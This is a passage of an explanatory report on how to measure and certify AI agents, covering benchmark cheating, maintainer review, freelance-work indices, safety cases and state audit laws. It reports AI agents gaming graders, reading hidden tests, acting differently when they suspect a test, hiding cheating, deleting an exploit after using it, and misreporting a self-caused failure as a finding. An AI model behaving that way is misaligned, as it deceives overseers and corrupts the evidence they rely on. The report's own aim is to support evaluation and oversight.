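Without cheating, the agent would have scored between 60% and 80%. Discarding the 20 bugs it cheated on would probably overstate its score. An agent has more reason to cheat on bugs it can't fix, so those 20 are likely to be harder than the rest.

GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted its cheating attempts. METR's standard rule counts them as failures, which gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no results remained for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The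 highest is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

How to score gamed passes depends on the decision being made. For a certificate, the company should count them as failures, because the agent hasn't yet shown that it can do those tasks. But if a tester wants to know whether a model is dangerous, counting cheating as failure could hide a dangerous ability, so the cautious assumption is that the model could have succeeded without cheating. METR was partly trying to answer this kind of question, namely whether the model could fully automate AI research. It concluded that the model couldn't, but based that conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

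If the testers can close the loophole, they should retest the agent on the same 20 bugs. If it then fixes 15 of them honestly, its score is 75% without any assumptions.

### When an agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is an agent's recognition that it is being tested. It is a problem even if the agent never accesses the answers, because the agent may behave differently in use. A maintenance agent might check every fix carefully when the task looks like a test but skip the checks when it looks like ordinary work, so the score would reflect only the careful behaviour.

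Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, and in 62.3% of the others. This doesn't show that suspicion makes agents cheat, because an agent that has found the planted clue has both more opportunity to cheat and more reason to suspect a trap. The comparison also misses any agent that recognised the test but didn't say so. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that agents behave well whenever they think they are being watched.

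METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests that testers would also notice worse behaviour. It would be more worried by a future model that showed far less misbehaviour, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. Testers therefore can't tell from a low cheating rate alone whether an agent is honest or hides its cheating well.

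### Remedies and their limits

#### Hidden tasks

Testers can keep the tasks secret and block access to places where models might find answers. NIST reports that Scale AI, which also tests models, found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, where many of the benchmarks were stored, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

Keeping tasks secret works well against memorised and published answers, but it doesn't protect the grader, and GPT-5.6 Sol accessed tests that were supposed to be hidden. Secrecy also does little about selective submission, because a developer can submit ten versions without seeing a task. It also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for faults, as engineers did with SWE-bench's.

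#### Reading transcripts

A transcript records what the agent did and wrote during an attempt. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation built a tool that uses a language model to search its transcripts, and found some agents that had looked up solutions and others that had gamed the grader. AISI combines a similar tool with manual review. According to National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They "Cheat"*, AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated undetected in the results it reports.

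Reviewers have to look at an agent's actions because its account of them is unreliable. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they admitted it and called it wrong less than half the time. The reasoning a model writes before acting isn't reliable either. In a CheatBench protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened it in its next action. Wang and colleagues mention an Anthropic model that deleted an exploit after using it. They also object that reviewing transcripts is expensive, detects cheating only after it has happened, and depends on unreliable detectors.

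Reading only a sample of the transcripts takes less work but leaves more doubt. If the software company reads 30 of 100 transcripts, chosen at random, and finds no cheating, up to eight of the 100 could still contain some, at 95% confidence. This assumes the reader recognises every case.

#### Explicit rules

The cheapest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. Phan and colleagues added a one-line reminder to their tasks, which changed the average CheatBench scores as follows:

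| Reminder | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| Told to do its own work | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| Told not to cheat | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

The reminders nearly eliminated cheating by GPT-6 Astra, but one of them slightly increased Gemini 3.8 Flash's score. Kouremetis also found that the effect of instructions varied by model. His strictest instructions, which listed forbidden acts and warned of automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but some instructions increased it in four models.

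Wording that never mentions cheating can affect cheating rates as much. In a chess test by Phan and colleagues, the prompt included a sentence about beating the best chess programs, which no language model can do by its own play. When they replaced it with a sentence about playing "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. An impossible task may leave an agent unsure what the tester wants, so some apparent dishonesty may come from a badly written test.

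A test with strict rules is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave without them. Phan and colleagues left explicit prohibitions out of most of their tasks for this reason, and because an agent might take a prohibition as a sign that somebody is checking. The software company can avoid the mismatch by giving the agent the same rules at work as in the test.

Whoever writes the instructions still has to think of the right rules. Under Kouremetis's stricter instructions, the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that simple instructions can sometimes manage the problem because developers have made models follow instructions almost too literally. He expects smarter models to get round the restrictions in ways nobody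 anticipated.

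## Test scores compared with work in use

Whether the maintenance agent's 80 passes came from skill, luck or gaming, the software company can compare them with real work. Its engineers can look at the fixes the agent writes for this month's bugs and decide whether they would accept them. Demonstrated performance, in this sense, is an agent's record on work that somebody wanted done, judged by the standards that normally apply to that work. There are four main forms, listed here from furthest from actual use to closest:

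1. Expert review: people who do the work for a living judge what the agent produced in a test.
2. Paid projects: the agent attempts a job that a client once paid for, and evaluators decide whether a client would have accepted the result.
3. Controlled trials at work: people do some of their own jobs with AI and some without, and researchers compare the results.
4. Unsupervised operation: the agent does the work alone, and customers or other road users live with the consequences.

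Testing an AI system in conditions closer to real use doesn't always give better evidence of its independent competence. A workplace trial has real deadlines and code, but it measures the combined performance of a person and an AI system.

### What maintainers thought of passing fixes

In March 2026 METR published a study of fixes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. It had four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 fixes and say whether they would accept them. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the fixes covered 95 of its 500 bug reports. Five models had written the fixes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and didn't know who or what had written each fix.

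Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions their project made years ago. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's, compared with 35 points lower without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the fixes that passed the grader.

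The adjustment is rough because it relies on a human acceptance rate of 68%, or 32 of 47 fixes. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 54% to 80%, so the model with 34% could have an adjusted score anywhere between 43% and 63%. METR's intervals leave out this uncertainty. But the maintainers also rated how close each fix was to being acceptable, and when METR counted every fix rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable as a success, scores were still about half of the grader's.

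Some rejected fixes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The automated grader runs tests, so it can't detect badly written code. This matters if the company counts readable code as part of maintenance.

METR also calculated 50% time horizons from both sets of decisions:

| Model | Automated grader | Maintainers |
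|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 has the second-longest horizon by the grader's scores but ties for the shortest by the judgments of the maintainers, who often faulted the quality of its code. The exact order is not very reliable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length, so the curves have to extend beyond the data. METR considers only the large overall drop robust.

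#### How far the result extends

METR doesn't claim the agents couldn't write acceptable fixes. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally read them and revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The study is too harsh a test for an agent that will work with a reviewer. It is closer to the right test for an agent that releases fixes overnight, since nobody will comment on those fixes before they reach users.

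The study also assumes that maintainers would have rejected every fix that failed the grader. METR checked this on 27 bug reports and found one exception. But the 27 weren't a random sample, and OpenAI's audit found many tests on the benchmark's hardest problems that reject correct fixes. If such tests are common elsewhere in the benchmark, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

The models all date from 2024 and 2025, and there is no simple way to apply the result to newer ones. If the maintenance agent with 80 passes lost half of them, it would have 40 acceptable fixes, but if it lost 24 points, it would have 56. Halving the score and subtracting 24 points give about the same result for agents that pass about half of their tests, but the results diverge for stronger agents. There is also weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than the grader's pass rates,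 but the trend mostly disappears when METR includes only the models that were the best at their release.

### When 65% means zero

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) applied the same kind of review to their own jobs at Epoch AI. They gave agents tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

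The same work can therefore score 65% or zero, depending on whether the score gives partial credit. Partial credit is useful to someone who will finish the job by hand, but meeting 65% of the requirements may take far less than 65% of the effort, since agents may be meeting the easy ones. For an agent working alone, the better measure is the share of finished work that somebody would accept.

Hong and colleagues describe one failure in a pilot experiment in which Astra had to test other models. Astra set the models' text output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed the finding, because the mistake was in the set-up. Checking that the program ran would not have caught the mistake.

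Epoch also removed one task from the set because Fable 5.1 could do it. The model usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that agents have mastered keeps a test difficult but lowers the average, so the 65% understates how much of Epoch's original task list agents can handle.

Expert review can cover many more tasks if each review is simple. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks. They found that AI systems were mostly improving gradually across many tasks at once, with few abrupt jumps in narrow areas. Gradual improvement makes one year's test results less likely to be useless the next. But all the tasks were text-based and chosen as suitable for language models, so the finding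 may not extend to work in which an agent has to operate software or move money.

### Projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses whole freelance projects, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a piece of edited audio. The researchers bought most of them from freelancers who had already done the work. Each of the 240 projects has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished version. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

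Three evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they accept the agent's version as at least equal to the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring guides for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

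In late 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed about six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. These were mostly cheap projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value. Many of the agents' failures were crude, such as empty or corrupted files, or a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

The rate has risen quickly since then. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026. IT Brew reported that by October the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were producing passable work around a fifth of the time. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has an interest in the newest figure, but even the July score shows that agents are no longer near zero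 on this work.

Part of the increase comes from better scaffolds. In 2025 the agents had up to $30 to spend on each project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until the second agent approved it or the budget ran out. The set-up is fair if a customer would get the same one, but the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% doesn't measure how much the models alone improved.

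#### How good is the judging?

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly all the work is bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the study's evaluators would agree on borderline work, where most of the difficult decisions will be as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work gets more complex. They did check every success again, which makes it unlikely that many of the early successes were mistakes.

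Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, and over several weeks a client might find faults that nobody would notice in 11.4 minutes. One agent, using GPT-5.5, had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The Center for AI Safety found that the agent's good-looking picture came from an image generator and that the 3D model was malformed. Someone has to open the 3D model to see this, so gaming can be a problem with demonstrated performance too.

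A second professional also might not always match the first. If other professionals passed only 68% of the time, the rate at which METR's maintainers accepted human fixes, 15.8% would be about 23% of the human level.

#### Which work the index leaves out

The index excludes projects that need conversation with a client, teamwork or physical labour. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, which rules out most server software. Every brief had to contain enough information to finish the job, so agents never need to ask what the client meant. These choices make the projects comparable, but they remove some of the main reasons freelancers are hard to replace. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that progress on the index should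 correlate with practical usefulness, but even a high score wouldn't mean agents could take over whole professions.

The index also helps test human working time as a proxy. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents could finish in minutes some programming or digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person does quickly. The relationship that METR found in software tasks therefore doesn't seem to hold across freelance work. A design agency would have no good reason to choose four hours, for example, as the limit below which agents could take any project.

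### Speed with an assistant

In 2025 METR published a trial in which open-source developers took longer to do their work when they used AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. METR now finds the slowdown slightly less surprising, because the grader passes fixes that maintainers would reject. If half of the passing fixes weren't good enough, developers would have had to spend time repairing them. The trial tested early tools, so it shouldn't be used to predict how much today's agents help or hinder developers.

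Even a current trial would measure how much an agent speeds up its user, which depends on more than the agent's independent competence. Suppose an engineer takes 60 minutes to fix a typical bug. One agent gets half of its fixes right, and she can check each in 10 minutes because they are short. When a fix is wrong, she does the job herself. Her average time is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes, so the agent saves her a third of her time. A second agent gets 80% of its fixes right, but they are long and tangled and take her 50 minutes each to check. Her average time is now 50 + 0.2 × 60 = 62 minutes, so this agent slows her down even though it is more competent than the first.

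Therefore, neither a slowdown nor a speed-up proves whether an agent can work alone. The company should use this kind of trial to decide whether to give its engineers an assistant. To decide whether the agent can work overnight, the company needs to know how many of the fixes would have been acceptable if nobody had checked them.

### The criterion problem

Validating a test requires a criterion to compare its scores with, and the difficulty of finding a good one is called the criterion problem. Judgements of real work also contain errors, so they cannot simply be treated as the truth that the test approximates.

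Some of these errors are noise. The maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had accepted. If a criterion is noisy, even a perfect test will seem to predict it badly. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

The company's test of 100 bugs had a reliability of about 0.86. If engineers' judgements of live fixes have a reliability of 0.5, the highest correlation the company can expect between the two is √(0.86 × 0.5), or about 0.66. A manager who found a correlation of 0.6 might dismiss the test as mediocre, even though 0.6 is close to that maximum and suggests the test measures nearly the right thing. But anybody with a poor test could also blame a low correlation on unreliable judgements, so the company should first measure how reliable the judgements are, for example by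 having two engineers judge the same fixes.

Records of real work also capture some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests, wrongly refuses 30 customers and wrongly pays 30 others. Twenty of the refused customers complain, and none of the overpaid ones do. The shop's complaints file then shows 20 errors, all refusals, although the agent made 60. It omits all 30 wrong payments, which are the more expensive errors. A test that correctly predicted 30 wrong payments would look wrong compared with this file.

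A different kind of selection affects comparisons between agents. If the company lets only agents that score above 80 work on its product, it won't learn how those that score 50 would have done. The scores of the agents it does use will be close together, so they will hardly correlate with performance at work, even if the test screened out bad agents very well.

The last difficulty is that the company would learn a lot about the agent's fixes from six months of live work, but by then it would probably be using a different model. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under eight months, and METR's study of maintainers already lacked the newest models when it was published.

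Tests have all of these problems too. Graders make mistakes, as SWE-bench's faulty tasks show, and builders choose tasks that a program can grade. A benchmark can also be out of date before anyone finishes checking it. When a test and a record of work disagree, either could be wrong, so somebody has to examine the cases where they differ. In METR's study, the maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes make this possible. If a maintainer rejected a fix because it left the bug in place, that is evidence that the grader was wrong, but a rejection over taste may be evidence against the maintainer's judgment instead.

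### Should demonstration replace testing?

A company has good reasons to skip the test and watch the agent at work. It sees the agent do the actual job, so it doesn't have to guess whether invented tasks resemble that job. The agent also can't have memorised the answers to bugs that users reported yesterday. This approach sometimes works well. Epoch, for example, can let a model make its basic charts because anyone can see in a few seconds whether a chart is acceptable, and a bad one does no harm if somebody looks at it before it is published.

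Suppose an agent that handles refunds makes one disastrous mistake in every 10,000 requests. A four-week trial at 2,000 requests a week would have about a 45% chance of including no such mistake. Testers can stage rare cases, but real work can reveal failures they didn't think of, though only if the trial lasts long enough.

People also correct an agent's errors without telling anyone. An engineer who finds a badly written fix while working on something else may tidy it up. If 20 of the agent's 100 fixes are bad and engineers quietly repair 15 of them, the company's records will show only five reversals, an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 20%. The recorded rate is especially misleading when the company is considering whether to remove the engineers, because their repairs would stop when they left.

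A live trial also involves people who never agreed to take part. Someone crossing the road in front of an untested car bears a risk so that its developer can learn. Waymo's long record without human drivers is far better evidence than any simulation, but the company couldn't responsibly have started by running cars without drivers. The refund agent's customers face smaller losses, though a wrongly refused refund may still matter a great deal to someone who needed the money.

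The shop can get some of the benefits of a live trial without the danger by letting the agent decide real requests while an employee, who can't see its decisions, handles them as usual. Comparing the two sets of decisions would reveal errors that complaints miss. But the shop still wouldn't learn how customers would respond to the agent, or whether some would learn to fool it, because the agent would never speak to them.

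Observing an agent's work in use is a good way to check whether a test worked, but a poor replacement for testing where failures are rare, hidden or harmful to others.

### What agreement would validate a test

A test that ranks agents correctly is enough for choosing between them, but deciding whether an agent may work alone requires roughly accurate scores.

The Remote Labor Index provides an unusually clear example. Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its threshold until its overall result for four earlier models matched the human one, and then applied it to two models it hadn't seen:

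| Models | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. But it overstated the two new models' automation rates by a factor of two to three. A client using it would have correctly picked the better model, but would also have accepted both as meeting a minimum automation rate of 15% when their actual rates were far lower.

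The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's own weaknesses. To inspect a 3D model properly, the judge has to operate professional software. The agents doing the projects are also bad at this, so the judge and the agents can fail in the same places. The same problem can arise whenever a test is compared with work. If the same language model grades both the company's test and its live fixes, the two results may agree because the model makes the same mistakes twice. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the two judgements have different sources of error, such as when one comes from automated tests and the other from experienced maintainers.

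Agreement also has to hold for agents that weren't used to set up the test. The automated judge looked accurate on the four earlier models because the researchers had tuned it to match them. It wasn't accurate in general, which became clear only when it was used on the new models.

An average across all kinds of work isn't enough either. In METR's study, the adjusted gap between the grader and the maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and 43 points for pytest, a testing tool. A company that corrected every score by the average of 24 points would underrate the scikit-learn fixes by 6 points and overrate the pytest fixes by 19.

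A correlation across a few agents would also be weak evidence. Suppose the software company tested ten agents, let each do reviewed work on its product, and found a correlation of 0.6 between their test scores and their results on the product. The 95% interval would run from about zero to 0.89, so the company still wouldn't know whether the test predicted anything. Few companies could try many more agents than that.

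Checking predictions about one agent would be more practical. Before the agent starts, the company could write down a prediction based on the 80 passes, such as that engineers will accept about 80% of the agent's fixes for new bugs. It would then draw 100 new bugs at random and have two engineers judge the fixes without knowing whether the agent or a colleague wrote them. If they accepted 50, the test would have failed as a guide for this work, however well it ranked agents elsewhere. If they accepted 78, the interval would run from about 69% to 85%, which supports the prediction but doesn't prove that the true rate is at least 80%.

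The company should make the same prediction for an agent that scored badly, under the same review. If the agent with 80 passes and one with 50 both had 78 fixes accepted, the first prediction would have come true, but the test would not have helped the company decide which agent to trust. The company would also have to check again whenever it replaced the model, because the automated judge went wrong on the next models it was used on.

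## What it takes to certify an agent

Suppose engineers accept 78 of the maintenance agent's 100 new fixes, close to the 80% the company predicted. Somebody still has to decide which uses, if any, 78% is good enough for. Certification is a decision by an accountable body that people may rely on a stated system for a stated use during a stated period. The body is accountable if it has to give reasons for its decision and bears some of the consequences when it is wrong. It could be a government agency or, at the online shop, the head of payments, as long as she answers for the refunds that go wrong.

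To certify an agent is to vouch for its work on a particular task, such as handling refunds. A score is only a measurement. An audit checks whether somebody met a set of requirements, and may concern a company's procedures more than its agent. A licence is legal permission to do something otherwise forbidden, like California's permits for driverless cars. An agent could have an excellent score, a developer that passes every audit and a legal right to operate, even if nobody has vouched for its work on refunds.

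Tabassi and colleagues think that the question of what evidence can certify agents will remain open as long as benchmark results don't reliably predict how agents behave in use. But governments have long certified people for difficult work, sometimes based partly on a count of hours.

### Pilots' hours

Since 2013 a US airline pilot has normally needed 1,500 hours of flight time. Congress ordered the change after a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people. Before the change, a co-pilot could start with about 250 hours. Military pilots can qualify with 750 hours, and graduates of some four-year aviation courses with 1,000. All must also pass a written test and a flight test.

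The good safety record after the change is weak evidence that the 1,500-hour rule worked. From August 2013, when the rule took effect, until January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger. But there had been no such crash between the Colgan crash near Buffalo and August 2013 either, and airlines changed their fatigue rules and stall training in the same period. When the Federal Aviation Administration wrote the rule, it couldn't find a measurable relationship between the 1,500 hours and accidents. Both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, so the rule wouldn't have stopped either of them from flying.

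The hours are very weak evidence that a pilot is safe. By the 3/*n* formula, 1,500 hours without a fatal accident put the upper bound on a pilot's fatal accident rate at one per 500 hours, while the rate for small aircraft in the United States is roughly one per 100,000. The hours also vary in the experience they provide, since a pilot working as an instructor can log most of them in clear weather near one airfield.

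The better defence of the rule, that pilots learn from flying, doesn't apply to most agents. A pilot with 1,500 hours has probably dealt with ice, a failed instrument and her own tiredness, and is a better pilot for it. But a self-driving car that has driven 50,000 test miles drives exactly as it did at the start if its developer leaves the model and its memory alone, so the miles can only be evidence of its competence. The developer can use the recordings to train a better version, but that version hasn't driven those miles itself.

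### Why a human pass means more

Lawyers in most US states have to pass a bar exam, but it isn't clear how much the exam protects clients. In the 1980s, four states stopped letting graduates of certain law schools skip it. Kyle Rozema compared lawyers licensed before and after the change in *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021). The two groups received public sanctions at similar rates for the first ten years of their careers, and only modest differences appeared later. Sanctions are rare and mostly punish misconduct, so this is weak evidence about competence, but it doesn't suggest that the exam alone protects clients much.

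The bar exam doesn't have to test everything a lawyer does, because nearly everybody who sits it has spent three years at law school. In 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez later estimated, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), that it scored at about the 48th percentile among people who pass. Even on his estimate, the model did about as well as a typical new lawyer, but that didn't show it could do a new lawyer's job. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

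The bar exam doesn't test whether someone can follow a case for six months, notice that a page is missing or ask what an unclear instruction means. An employer can still infer that a person who passes can probably do these things, because in people these abilities tend to occur together with the ones the exam tests, and the candidates have had similar training. A machine that passes may lack the abilities that the exam leaves out.

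A model that answers one exam question correctly can fail even a similar one. Roig describes an experiment in which Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved easy problems published before September 5, 2021, but none published later. A person who can solve an easy problem from August can nearly always solve one from October. In another study that Roig cites, adding one irrelevant clause to mathematics questions cut models' performance by up to 65%. These models are old, and newer ones may not fail this way, but an examiner can't assume that they won't.

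A defender of exams for machines can reply that the link between exam and job is an empirical matter for people too, and that researchers can measure it for machines. They could give twenty agents both the bar exam and a set of real legal tasks, and see whether the scores go together. In some ways machines are easier to certify than people. An examiner can run the same agent a thousand times without tiring it, and a result for one copy applies to every identical copy, whereas each pilot needs her own flight test. (The disadvantage of identical copies is that they share their faults, so one mistake in a refund rule can appear in every shop that uses the agent.)

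The reply is right in principle, but it makes the exam less important. To measure the link, somebody has to collect real legal work and judge how well each agent does it, which already gives direct evidence about those agents. The exam is still useful as a first check on the next model, since it takes less work, but the link may not hold for that model. Similarly, the automated judge of freelance work gave wrong results for models newer than those used to tune it.

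### Safety cases

Aviation, nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases for systems that no single test can cover. The developer writes the case and an assessor tries to find fault with it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for autonomous systems that include machine learning, divide a case into claims about the system, evidence that provides the factual basis for those claims, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports them.

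The main claim is usually too vague to test, so the developer replaces it with more precise ones. For the refund agent, "the agent is safe to use" could become "the agent may issue refunds of up to $200 without review until June". The shop can then divide this into claims about ordinary requests, fraud, private data and what happens when the payment system is down, and keep dividing until it can check each claim against evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask for a reason why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. The four claims about refunds don't establish it if the shop has overlooked another kind of request.

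The most useful part of their method is the search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a trial in which the agent paid a thief. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the shop discovers that its grader never checks what the agent promised customers, the agent may still be good, but its test score is weaker evidence than it seemed. The shop can answer this defeater by checking the promises, which adds a new claim and new evidence to the case.

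UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American standards body UL first published in 2020, applies this approach to self-driving vehicles. The developer has to produce a safety case, address long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and have an independent assessor check the result. The standard sets no minimum number of test miles or maximum crash rate. After release, the developer has to keep measuring whether the claims hold. If the case assumes that the car detects pedestrians at a certain distance, for instance, late detections on the road count against the case even if the car never hits anyone.

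Without a required pass mark, much depends on the assessor. A developer can write hundreds of pages to support a conclusion it has already reached, and a busy regulator may approve them because they look thorough. This happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its writers had missed the hazard and largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

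Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case, an attempt to show that the claim is false. Its author should preferably be someone who gains nothing from the agent's approval. For the refund agent, the shop could pay a former fraudster or a skeptical accountant to spend a week trying to get money out of it.

### A number or a standard?

California sets a numerical distance requirement for permits, while the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase resembles the British legal test for careless driving, which compares a driver with a competent and careful one. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

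This is a higher standard than matching the average driver. Suppose, using invented shares, that drunk, tired and reckless people drive 10% of all miles and cause half of all injury crashes. Everyone else, the careful drivers, would then crash at about 56% of the average rate (0.5 / 0.9). A car that was 20% safer than average would still crash about 44% more often than careful drivers do (0.8 / 0.56). Waymo's injury crash rate on city streets, at 18% of the human average, would be about a third of the careful drivers' rate. Nobody has good figures for the real shares, which is a practical weakness of the standard.

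With a numerical threshold, a developer knows in advance what it has to achieve, two assessors will reach the same verdict, and a court can check whether the threshold was met. But a company can meet a mileage threshold for self-driving cars by driving them on easy roads. An assessor who asks what a careful and competent driver would have done can also count blocking an ambulance as a failure, even if there was no crash.

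A careful and competent clerk checks eligibility before paying a refund. An agent that pays first and turns out to be right hasn't met that standard, even though its error count is zero. Two managers may still disagree about what a competent clerk would do with an angry customer and a lost receipt. The shop can reduce this disagreement by basing its grading rules on the standard and setting a number for how often the agent must satisfy them.

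### What exists for general AI agents

No official American scheme for AI developers certifies that an agent can do a stated job. The autonomy certificates that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose come closest, since they would depend on the agent's own performance, but they have no legal force. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, publishes advice on evaluation and began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. Standards may one day give certifiers criteria to use, but NIST doesn't issue certificates of competence for agents.

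#### Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, companies that have trained a very large model and have annual revenues above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the result.

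Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines the developer as a company, reporting whether it substantially complied with the law and assessing its internal controls. The developer's main duty is to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant even if its model got half of all refunds wrong.

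Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts few candidates at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

#### California

California passed two related laws in September 2026. Under AB 1405, which regulates auditors rather than agents, the state must set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits that the law covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must follow independence rules and sign a statement that they did the audit as the law requires.

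SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The state must publish its criteria for choosing them by January 2028. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a framework for assessing AI systems and models. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines the audit more narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Developers don't have to hire these auditors, and the law isn't a state endorsement of any AI system.

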